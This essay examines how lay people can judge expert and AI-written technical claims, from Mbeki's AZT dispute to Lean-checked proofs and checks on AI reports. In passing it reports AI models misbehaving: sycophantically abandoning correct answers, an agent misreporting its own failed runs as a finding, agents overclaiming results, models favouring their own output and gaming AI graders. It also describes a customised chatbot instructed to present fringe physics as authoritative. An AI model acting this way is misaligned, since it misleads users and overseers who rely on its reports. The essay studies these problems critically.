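The vaccine scare fails the test of constitutive work. At a press conference in 1998, Andrew Wakefield said that the combined vaccine might cause autism and recommended separate injections. The paper he was publicising described 12 children, and the parents of eight said their behaviour had begun to change within two weeks of vaccination. But the paper stated, "We did not prove an association."

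Some parents were bound to notice the first signs of autism soon after the vaccination by coincidence. More than 500,000 British children a year received the vaccine, usually at about 13 months old. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 500 of them was autistic and that their parents first noticed signs at a random point in the following year. Each year, about 38 of these 1,000 children (1,000 × 2/52) would show their first signs within two weeks of the injection, even if the vaccine had nothing to do with it. Eight such cases were therefore very weak evidence that the vaccine caused autism.

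The result depends on which claim is tested. Wakefield's public claim about the vaccine's risk had no research behind it, but the weaker claim that doctors should study the 12 children further was based on observations. Weinel accepts that research on the vaccine could reasonably continue, but he also says that the debate failed the test at every later stage. He does not establish this, because he discusses only the events of 1998 and not the later research by Wakefield and others.

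#### Intelligent design

Supporters of intelligent design hold that living things are too complex to have evolved without a designer. They want American schools to teach this in science lessons as a rival to evolution. Weinel thinks they can get past his other criteria. They present their claims as new, so they can say that biologists have not yet had a chance to argue with them. They also have a list of published articles, and one of them, Michael Behe, is a biochemist.

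Weinel rejects the claim because it lacks continuity with science. Collins and Evans allow for scientific revolutions, but expect revolutionaries to change no more of science than their findings require. Intelligent design would let scientists explain a feature of an organism as the work of an unspecified supernatural being. No observation could count against such an explanation, and it would leave nothing to investigate. In a 2005 case about schools in Dover, Pennsylvania, a federal judge ruled for similar reasons that intelligent design was not science.

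This criterion does not catch the AIDS sceptics, as Weinel himself says. They mostly accepted the ordinary methods of science and at first tried to publish in ordinary journals. People can also avoid the test of explicit argument by presenting an old claim as a new one, as the treatment of intelligent design shows.

### Who decides how to apply the criteria

Weinel describes his three cases as extreme and expects others to be less clear. The criteria classify all three as inauthentic controversies, so these cases cannot show whether the criteria would recognise a genuine one. The 2009 dispute over prostate cancer screening tests this. Specialists were arguing openly, they had run large trials, and nobody wanted to abandon medical science, so the criteria correctly classify the controversy as genuine. A patient could not use this result to decide whether to have the test, but could conclude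 that a doctor on either side may be giving a defensible opinion.

The criteria also depend on everyone knowing which scientific community is relevant. This is often unclear when several specialties compete, as American Scientist's reviewer said of Collins and Evans's whole scheme.

A more worrying problem is that Mbeki himself appealed to at least three of the criteria. He said that scientists disagreed about AZT, that its critics were real experts and that their claims had a scientific basis. But he treated any two conflicting papers as a controversy, prizes and professorships as expertise, and publication in a journal as proof that a claim rested on sound work, so the dispute was genuine by his standards.

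Weinel can answer that Mbeki applied the criteria badly, but then someone has to judge which application is right. If those judges disagree, others have to judge them, and so on without end. Weinel admits this but replies pragmatically that politicians who receive conflicting advice have to choose anyway, and without rules they will probably choose whatever suits their politics. It is an improvement if the criteria lead people to agree some of the time, and when they don't, they may at least show what people disagree about.

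This is a fair defence, but the criteria will restrain a government only if it accepts a strict reading of them before it knows the result. Suppose Mbeki's government had agreed in early 1999 that a controversy requires several independent research groups to have argued against a drug in the previous five years. One review article from Perth could not have met that standard, but it would have been enough if the government had agreed only that some scientists must disagree.

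## What changes when the technical material is written by AI

Weinel's criteria and Goldman's sources of evidence both apply to a non-specialist judging people, such as an expert witness or a dissident scientist. But large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce technical text on any subject without a specialist writing each answer.

Collins and Evans rank people's knowledge by how they acquired it, so reading an expert-sounding AI answer can't take someone beyond the levels attainable by reading. Someone who asks a chatbot for a plain explanation of how AZT works gains popular understanding, while someone who asks for the trial results and works through the papers gains primary source knowledge. A person who pastes the answer into an email but can't draw any inferences from it has only beer-mat knowledge.

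Interactional expertise comes from conversation, but talking with a chatbot may not provide it. Collins and Thorne argue that the models have missed the conversations that matter, because specialists decide what to take seriously largely by talking in small groups, while models learn mainly from written text. Someone who questions a chatbot for months will get good practice in the field's vocabulary, but will learn about specialists' private opinions only where somebody wrote them down.

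### Fluent text hides difficulty

Readers of simplified science feel less need to consult an expert (the easiness effect), and a chatbot will simplify almost anything on request. It also writes just as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors' answers to patients' questions on a health website with a language model's answers to the same questions. Four physicians graded the model's answers for accuracy. Lay readers then rated how well they understood each answer on a five-point scale. The accurate AI answers averaged 4.53, the inaccurate ones 4.56 and the doctors' answers 4.32.

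The doctors had written quickly, and some of their answers contain spelling mistakes and abbreviations. A person's muddled explanation can be a sign that they do not understand the subject, but readers of the inaccurate AI answers had no such sign.

Readers also treat clarity as a reason for trust. Survey respondents in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) trusted AI more because its answers were clear and its tone objective. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), Łajewska and Balog asked people to pick the more trustworthy of two AI answers, one of which was objectively better. Quality, clarity and the participants' prior knowledge all influenced their choices. Explanations of where an answer came from helped them choose the better one.

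### Length, references and vocabulary cost nothing

Mbeki was impressed by the length of the Perth Group's review and its "millions of references". Neither showed that the review was right, but they did show that somebody had spent a long time on it. A chatbot can produce a long answer with technical terms and thirty references in a minute, so these features are no longer evidence of effort.

Citations in AI-written answers still impress people. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants asked questions and received a language model's answers with no citations, one or five. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had picked them at random from earlier questions. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed people's preferences between answers from models that search the web. Irrelevant citations counted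 in an answer's favour almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29).

AI models sometimes cite references that do not exist. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared four pairs of older and newer models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families on research-level mathematics, without internet access. In every pair, the newer model cited much more and invented more references per answer. The share of references that were invented rose from 10% to 20% for DeepSeek but fell from 22% to 15% for the largest Qwen models. *ResearchMath-14K* suggests that training with search tools teaches models to cite routinely, and that they continue when they cannot search. A chatbot that can look papers up may therefore do better.

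Specialists miss invented references too, even when they are experts in the technology that produces them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an audit of 17,842 papers that experts had written and reviewed for three leading conferences on language technology. The audit found invented references in 0.28% of the papers from 2024 and 2.59% of those from 2025.

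### The question steers the evidence

A published paper is the same for every reader, but a chatbot writes its answer in response to a question, and the question's wording can affect the conclusion. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked each model about a treatment in a positive form ("Is X safe for Y?") and a negative one ("Is X dangerous for Y?"), giving it the same clinical trial abstracts both times. Another model then judged whether the two answers reached the same conclusion.

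| Questions compared | Same conclusion, positive question asked twice | Same conclusion, positive and negative versions |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 76.2% | 72.0% |
| Single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% |
| Conversations of four turns | 78.4% | 70.7% |

The effect of wording is fairly small. Models gave contradictory answers about a quarter of the time even when the researchers repeated the same question, and reversing the wording added only about four percentage points. The effect was larger in conversations, where the simulated patient went on to mention a friend's experience and then announced a decision.

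Models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites experiments in which just asking "Are you sure?" made models abandon correct answers. A claim in the first person swayed models more than the same claim attributed to someone else. There are ways to reduce the problem. In *SWAY* (2026), a model that reasoned step by step followed the evidence it was given instead of the assumption built into the question.

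A reader can also ask an AI a question without seeing that it contains a mistake. Collins and his colleagues asked several models to write up LIGO's supposed detection of a black hole merging with a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Neutron stars cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the responses mentioned this. None mentioned that the black hole, at 1,000 solar masses, was too heavy for LIGO to have detected the merger. A lay person who had read the story on a careless website would have received a fluent paper about an impossible event.

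### There is no author to check

The physicists who dismissed Clapham's paper looked him up, and Cherry asked what sort of journal had printed the Perth Group's review. A chatbot's answer has no author with a career, colleagues or a reputation to lose. Three of Goldman's five sources of evidence (interests, track record and other experts' assessments) therefore no longer apply to the writer of the text. The company that makes the model has interests, and the model has scores on standard tests, but an average score over thousands of questions with known answers is weak evidence of whether one answer about a disputed drug is right.

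A second chatbot is a poor substitute for a second expert. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared comments by experts and four models on the same research papers, and found that the models' comments overlapped with one another more than the experts' did. The models may have agreed because they were right, but they also learn from much the same text, so their agreement is partly like that of a guru's followers, in Goldman's terms.

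Readers trust a text less when they know it has no human author. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants trusted text labelled as human more than text labelled as AI. Shekar and colleagues' participants, who had no labels, guessed the source correctly only about half the time. The lack of an author does not put people off chatbots in general, however. A survey in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* found average trust of 3.82 in physicians as a source of health information, 3.66 in chatbots and 3.26 in search engines, even though a search engine usually leads to a page whose publisher the reader can identify.

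### Collins's studies of language models

Collins and Thorne use the physicists' rejection of Clapham's paper as their example of what language models lack, though they did not show the paper to any model. They argue that when a new idea first appears, its critics mostly discuss it aloud, so there is little writing for a model to learn from. Once specialists have made up their minds, their verdict is in print and a model can repeat it.

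In April 2025, Collins and Thorne asked 18 models whether vaccines cause autism. All said no, and most mentioned that Wakefield's study had been discredited or retracted. To see what models do without a written verdict, Collins and Thorne adapted the famous Monty Hall puzzle into a question that nobody had discussed. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the others goats. The host opens a different box, shows a goat and offers the contestant the remaining box. The contestant should switch, because the first choice had a one-in-three chance of being the car, so the remaining box has a two-in-three chance.

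Collins and Thorne set the Monty Hall problem "after the apocalypse", when a goat might be worth more than a car. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with the first box. They put the question to 20 AI models, and every answer was to switch. All ten people who answered the same question considered that the survivors might prefer the goat.

The contrast between the people and the models is less clear than it looks. Fourteen people replied, but Collins and Thorne left out four: two who gave only a bare answer and two who disputed the original solution. The people had also just been given an explanation of the ordinary puzzle, so the apocalypse would have stood out as the one new element. Still, it is striking that 20 models missed a point that occurred to ten people.

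Collins and Thorne expect later models to pass once people have discussed the puzzle online. They think this happened with an earlier version with glass doors, which ChatGPT failed in 2023 and later solved. They conclude that models seem to get cleverer because people write more, not because the models reason better. The test could not establish this conclusion, which is hard to reconcile with the new mathematical proofs that models have since found and computers have checked. They do allow that machines can contribute to fields whose rules are so settled that research consists of solving set puzzles, which may include some mathematics. Their argument is more persuasive about fields where specialists still disagree over whom to believe.

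A second study, *Large language models eroding science understanding*, shows how easily someone can change what a model treats as the consensus. In November 2025 Collins, the Cardiff physicists Hartmut Grote and Patrick Sutton, and two other colleagues set up two customised versions of ChatGPT 5.1 without retraining the model. Each version drew on ten papers from the fringe-physics server viXra. One set covered gravitational waves and the other the fine-structure constant, a number of about 1/137 that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. They instructed the model to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to give references that led back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject, and the rest took a few hours more.

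Grote and Sutton set questions and marked the answers out of ten. On six questions about gravitational waves, the ordinary ChatGPT 5.1 averaged 7.9 and the customised version 1.4. On the fine-structure constant, the ordinary version averaged 7.8, while the customised one received mostly zeros. Physicists have not found a deeper law that explains the constant's value. The customised version replied that the literature contained one and listed ten derivations, including some from the packing of spheres, knots in space-time and the mathematics of chaos. A lay reader might have wondered how ten such different explanations could all be right, but another answer described the formulas as "mutually consistent".

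The study did not test lay readers. Collins and his colleagues infer that the public would not notice anything wrong, partly because the non-physicists on their own team would have needed help to notice. The physicists who chose the papers also marked the answers, and apparently knew which version had written each one. Any resulting bias matters little for the main result because the gap in marks is so wide. That result is that a few days' work can make a capable model present fringe physics as established. The study does not show that an ordinary chatbot tends to do this, and the marks for the unmodified version suggest the opposite.

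Neither study tested the models of late 2026. Some evidence suggests that newer models resist instructions to mislead. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that several leading models argued effectively for conspiracy theories when researchers told them to, but GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused. However, a request to promote a conspiracy is easy to recognise. It may be much harder for a model to object when it is told to rely on ten professional-looking physics papers.

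### How well lay readers judge AI answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) measured how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In the study, 301 people in the United States saw questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, which the models got right only about half the time.

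Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, a perfect judge would always be more confident in the right one, and someone guessing would be more confident in it half the time. The participants were more confident in the right one about 59% or 60% of the time. The models' internal probabilities, which the participants could not see, were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about reliability that the models' explanations did not convey.

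Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting errors. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues selected explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's judgements improved.

Today's models are right far more often than these were, so trusting them is more often justified, but that does not make the reader a better judge. Suppose readers accept 90% of a model's right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. An accepted answer then has a 51% chance of being right if the model is right half the time, and a 95.3% chance if the model is right 95% of the time. In both cases the reader's judgement adds very little to the model's own reliability.

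Shekar and colleagues' study, which used an older model, supports the same conclusion. Its 300 participants rated the inaccurate AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and were about as inclined to follow them. When they guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written an answer, they were almost as confident when wrong as when right.

People can learn to distrust a bad source, but apparently only if someone tells them when it is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with questions about science, logic and probability. In the third, 420 students answered 30 questions and then received advice from an AI on five of them. On the first four, the AI argued for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with others. The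 fifth was a question the student had answered correctly with great confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with the AI, while others saw only a one-line hint.

| Type of advice | Students learned the right answer after each question | Gave up their correct answer, AI had been right before | Gave up their correct answer, AI had been wrong before |
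|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

When people got no feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not significantly reduce the AI's influence (the difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant). Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug's long-term effects also lacks feedback, because the right answer may not be known for years.

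In the fourth experiment, which gave everyone feedback, the advisers were either GPT-5 or other people. On the final question, GPT-5 persuaded 63% of participants when it argued for a false answer, while human advisers persuaded 33%. Jones and colleagues instructed the AI to argue for the answer they assigned it, so these figures show how persuasive a model can be, not how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use.

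AI does not do better than human experts in every comparison. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators at beginner, advanced and expert level compared 70 pairs of answers to questions about drug treatment, and each preferred the physicians' answers to ChatGPT's at least 97% of the time. The beginner found false information in 46% of ChatGPT's answers and the expert in 56%, although the evaluators often disagreed about which answers contained it.

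A preference for AI answers isn't always a mistake. According to *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both therapists and general users rated AI answers above those of licensed therapists. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, three physiotherapists rated an AI answer more accurate than a human one, though the AI answer was about 290 words long and the human one 55. Such studies cannot show that lay people are easily fooled, because the experts liked the same answers. Shekar and colleagues' result is more worrying because physicians had separately identified which answers were poor.

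### When a model beats a lone reader

A person reading alone sees only the papers they find or are sent. The 1,500 pages that Mbeki passed to Makgoba were a small fraction of the literature on AZT. A model trained on much of the published scientific literature has a far better sample, and in technical subjects most of it is mainstream. Collins and his colleagues accept that this usually leads models to give mainstream answers.

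Their own results support using a model. All 18 models gave the specialists' view on vaccines and autism, and the ordinary ChatGPT 5.1 scored between 6 and 10 on every question about subjects that attract a lot of fringe writing. Models can also assess individual papers. In the study of research paper appraisals, the models' written comments resembled each expert's about as closely as the experts' comments resembled one another, although one of the four models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave numerical ratings quite unlike the experts'.

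This weakens the argument from missing immersion for the cases that most concern a minister. Mbeki needed to know that nearly all the specialists supported giving AZT to pregnant women. That was in print by October 1999, so he did not need to hear the gossip at AIDS conferences. A model could have reported it without information on how the specialists had reached their view of Duesberg. It would be less help with a claim like Weber's of 1996, which the literature barely discussed.

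Unlike a paper, a chatbot can also answer follow-up questions, such as what a term means, how many trials there were or what the critics say. Conversation seems to help people recognise the truth. During the earlier questions in Jones and colleagues' third experiment, students without feedback accepted the AI's answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% when it was false. One-line hints produced no such gap.

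But the reader has to supply the right information and ask the right questions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. Given the full scenario, the models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used other sources such as an internet search. A lack of medical knowledge in the models was therefore not the main problem in this trial. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old, and better ones may ask more questions of their own.

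### A president asks a chatbot about AZT

Suppose a president in Mbeki's position had a modern chatbot in October 1999, trained on everything published up to then. He first asks, "What are the benefits and risks of giving AZT to pregnant women with HIV?"

A good answer would give the reductions in infection found in the trials, the harms to adults on high doses and the signs of damage in a few exposed children. It would add that nobody yet knew the effects over decades, but that researchers and regulators still supported the treatment. The president would have learned in a minute roughly what the Medicines Control Council later told his health minister.

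He then asks, "What scientific evidence shows that AZT is dangerous to mothers and babies?" The chatbot could list the same harms, add the Perth Group's argument that the drug cannot work, and stop there. Every sentence might be accurate and every reference real, and the list would look like a case against the drug. But the same question about penicillin would also produce such a list, since penicillin occasionally kills people who are allergic to it. The answer would not help the president decide whether AZT is a good drug, because good and bad drugs would get similar answers.

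A careful chatbot would mention the benefits without being asked. Yun and colleagues' results suggest that changing the wording alone would seldom reverse its conclusion. About 24 of every 100 pairs of answers conflicted when they asked the same question twice, and about 28 when they reversed its wording. But the president's second question is more one-sided than theirs because it asks only for evidence on one side. They also fixed the documents in advance, whereas a chatbot that searches the web may find different ones for each question.

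The president could then write that the drug's defenders take money from its manufacturer, and ask whether that changes the answer. If the answer stayed the same, he could keep rephrasing the question until he liked the reply, and no specialist would be there to object. Mbeki, by contrast, apparently had to break off contact with the South African specialists in 1999 to stop hearing their criticism.

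The president might also be using a customized chatbot. An adviser who distrusted AZT could upload the papers by Duesberg and the Perth Group and instruct the chatbot to treat them as authoritative, in less time than Collins's team spent on viXra. The president could then ask his first, neutral question and get the answer that the drug was poison.

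## Checks on AI-written work that do not need immersion

A president who can't follow the pharmacology of AZT can still ask whether a chatbot's answer is correct, whether it means what it appears to mean, and whether it matters for his decision. How much he can settle without a specialist depends on which question he is asking and on the kind of material. He can settle the most in mathematics, where a computer can now check whether a proof is correct.

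### How a computer checks a proof

Finding an answer can be much harder than checking it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers that multiply to give 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 does. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, makes whole proofs checkable in this way. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) explains that a formal proof is one that someone, in practice a computer, has checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. It must include the steps a human reader would take for granted. A small program inside Lean, called the kernel, checks that each step follows by fixed rules from axioms or earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step does not.

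On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, which would take about 16 years to read at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day.

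The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified that it was correct. These communities maintain Lean and its main library of checked mathematics, Mathlib. They applied four criteria:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one.
2. The code compiles, which means that Lean processes all of it without errors.
3. The code proves that statement and not a different one.
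4. The proof is valid according to the kernel and other checking programs.

Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. One of them, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out cheating by adding the desired conclusion as an extra axiom and then "proving" it in one step. Rubinstein (2026) published the scripts for these checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* so that anyone can repeat them.

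The kernel could contain a mistake. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people found a spate of bugs in Lean's kernel and similar programs in 2026, partly because AI had become good at finding them. Some users worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen one try this without being told to. The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different programmers, since a false proof would then have to exploit a flaw in every one. Breitner went further and wrote a checker with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false result. This checker also accepted Alpöge's proof.

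Rubinstein ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had found the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT did the same. An AI tool could misreport a result, so this would be a serious weakness if nobody else had checked. But other people also ran the checking programs, which give the same result whoever runs them, so a false report would have conflicted with theirs.

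Someone who has never used Lean has to trust that the checkers all really ran the programs. Everyday social sense is enough to judge that, as it is to judge whether the Moon landings happened. The checkers worked at different institutions, and any of them could have become famous by finding an error.

The reader learns that the hypothesis is true but not why. Even number theorists were in much the same position at first. Rubinstein's draft guide of 22 November is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

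### Whether it is the right theorem

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone must still confirm that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a simple example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and the exponent *n* is a whole number of 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero, which makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement.

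People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose a typing error required the exponent to be both greater than 3 and less than 3. No number meets that condition, so the theorem would be true but empty, and Lean would correctly accept a very short proof of it. A reader who saw only "checked in Lean" would think that someone had proved Fermat's theorem.

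Other people had written the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis well before the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the statement, and specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. A non-specialist can't judge the statement but can ask who wrote it and when, because a statement that other people published in advance is much harder to tailor to a proof.

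Such a statement isn't always available. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. According to a post on Xena, the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

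People can also assume too much about what a Lean file contains. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290, the code does not include even a statement of the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Terence Tao and other mathematicians now support a public registry of Lean results, which Tao (2026) announced in *Palomar*. It is meant for people who can't tell from the code whether it proves what its authors describe.

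### What a correct result means in practice

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results about lattice cryptography, again found by a Claude model and checked in Lean. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and some questions about lattices in hundreds of dimensions are so hard that engineers use them to protect data. The United States has chosen two lattice systems, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, as standards meant to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic's main result was a much faster quantum attack on certain problems of the same family.

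A reader could be sure that the theorem was correct and still not know whether the standards were safe. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, answered that question in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group explained that the new attack on the two standards needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach.

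An attack can be faster in theory but useless in practice because the theorem describes how the number of steps it takes grows as the problem gets larger. In an invented example with a problem of size *n*, the old attack takes 2ⁿᐟ² steps and the new one takes 2 to the power of 20 × (log₂ *n*)².

| Size *n* | Steps in the old attack | Steps in the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
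| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2³³⁸⁰ |
| 65,536 | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ | 2⁵¹²⁰ |

The new attack is much better than the alternative at large sizes but much worse at 256. Both standards fix the corresponding size at 256 and gain security by combining more components of that size. Lean can check the formulas, but a reader has to know how the standards work to see which row of the table applies.

The panel advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, to use the highest security level they can, and to combine systems that rest on different mathematics. It expected the attack to improve, but did not know whether improvements would ever threaten the standards. Someone with a popular understanding of cryptography could follow this advice but could not have produced it. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) gave general readers the main point on the day of publication.

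Readers could easily confuse these results with other news from the same week. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the older cryptography that now protects the internet. These weaknesses have nothing to do with lattices and do not affect the new standards. Someone who merged the two stories might conclude that AI had broken the new standards and wrongly decide to stay with the old systems. The companies have not published the weaknesses, so outsiders can't check them and have to rely on the companies and the US government.

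### Work that has no proof to check

Most AI-written work, such as reports, charts and research plans, contains no theorem for Lean to check. The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

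In an earlier round of the same grading, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, called a score of 65% a failed task, because a person still has to find and fix every mistake. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A lay reader would probably have accepted the finding, but asking how many runs had produced no answer, and why, might have exposed the mistake without any knowledge of how to run the experiment.

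Epoch chose the tasks, set the standard and graded the work, so some lost marks may reflect its own taste, for instance in chart design, though the faulty experiment was not a matter of taste.

In the November tests, the models also rated their own output above better human work. This is a problem for anyone who asks a chatbot to grade a chatbot's report. Newer models may not solve it. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse. Using a different company's model may help, but different models also tend to make similar comments on the same paper. A model may also learn to produce what an AI grader rates highly. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at this, even when the result isn't what the user wanted (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

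A second model is more useful for finding particular faults than for grading a report, because a score of nine out of ten gives the reader nothing to check. If the model flags a total in a table that doesn't match the text, the reader can add up the column.

People can often judge work they could not do themselves if they have a professional's version to compare it with. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test in which human evaluators compare AI work on real freelance projects, such as architecture and animation, with a paid professional's work. They judged Claude Fable 5's work at least as good on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best AI agent when the test began. Most people who ask an AI for a report can't make this comparison, because they used the AI to avoid paying a professional.

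### Four cheaper checks

**Opening the cited sources** exposes invented references and claims that a source does not support. It would also have exposed the selective quotation in Brink's case against AZT, since the sentence after one quotation recommended the treatment. Checking a few references at random is not very reliable. If three of thirty are bad, a sample of five will include at least one of them only 43% of the time, and a sample of ten 72% of the time. It is better to open the two or three on which the conclusion depends. This check misses whatever the answer left out, and it won't reveal that specialists stopped believing a paper years ago.

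**Asking the opposite question**, preferably in a new conversation, helps when the first question was one-sided. A president who has asked for evidence that AZT is dangerous should also ask for evidence that it protects babies, and then ask how specialists weigh the two. If the answers conflict, he can't rely on either alone. He also can't conclude that his wording caused the conflict, because models often give contradictory answers to the same question. If the answers agree, they may share a mistake. For example, a chatbot restricted to ten fringe papers will draw on those papers whichever way he asks.

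**Trying the result in practice** works well for a spreadsheet formula, a repair or a short program. The user can start with cases where the right answer is known. Epoch AI did this when Claude built a copy of one of its economic models. The copy looked good, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the original's (*How close is AI to taking my job?*, 2026). Measuring the result is also safer than relying on a model's own account of its success. Owen and Bye (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026) tested whether AI agents could invent a training method to match a recent human one. The best achieved 15% of the human method's gains, and Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

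Trials miss rare failures. A program that fails once in 100 uses has an 82% chance of passing 20 trials. Trials also can't reveal slow harms, such as a drug's effects decades later. For important software, engineers can combine trials with proof. Amazon's cloud business does this for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, Amazon's engineers prove security properties of a model of Cedar in Lean and then test whether the real code behaves like the model. The proof covers every case for the model but doesn't cover the real code.

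**Asking an immersed specialist** is the only one of the four checks that can reveal what a field privately thinks of a claim, as Collins found when he asked physicists about Weber's last paper. It is also usually the best way to learn whether a correct result matters. It can be quick if the question is narrow, such as "Would anyone in your field change what they do because of this?" But specialists can share a bias, answer outside their own subject or overlook details. For example, experts in language technology let invented references into their own conference papers, and a patient outsider could have caught these references by looking them up.

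| Material | What a non-specialist can check | What still needs a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checked in Lean | Whether several independent people reran the check, and who wrote the formal statement and when | Whether the statement has the intended meaning, and why it matters |
| Proof in ordinary prose | Whether a formal version exists, and of which theorem | Whether the argument is sound |
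| Software | Whether it gives the right answer in known cases | Rare failures and security |
| Summary of medical research | Whether the sources exist and support it, and whether recent reviews agree | How much weight each study deserves, and what is missing |
| Data analysis | Totals, missing results and agreement with known figures | Whether the method could answer the question |
| News of a security flaw | Which systems it affects, and whether an independent panel has assessed it | How much an attack would cost in practice |

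Formal proofs should become more common in mathematics. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to check a paper in Lean. As this gets easier, a non-specialist can reasonably ask why a surprising theorem comes without a formal proof. Sometimes there is a good reason, such as that Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, still lacks many definitions. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines of code, before any attempt at a proof.
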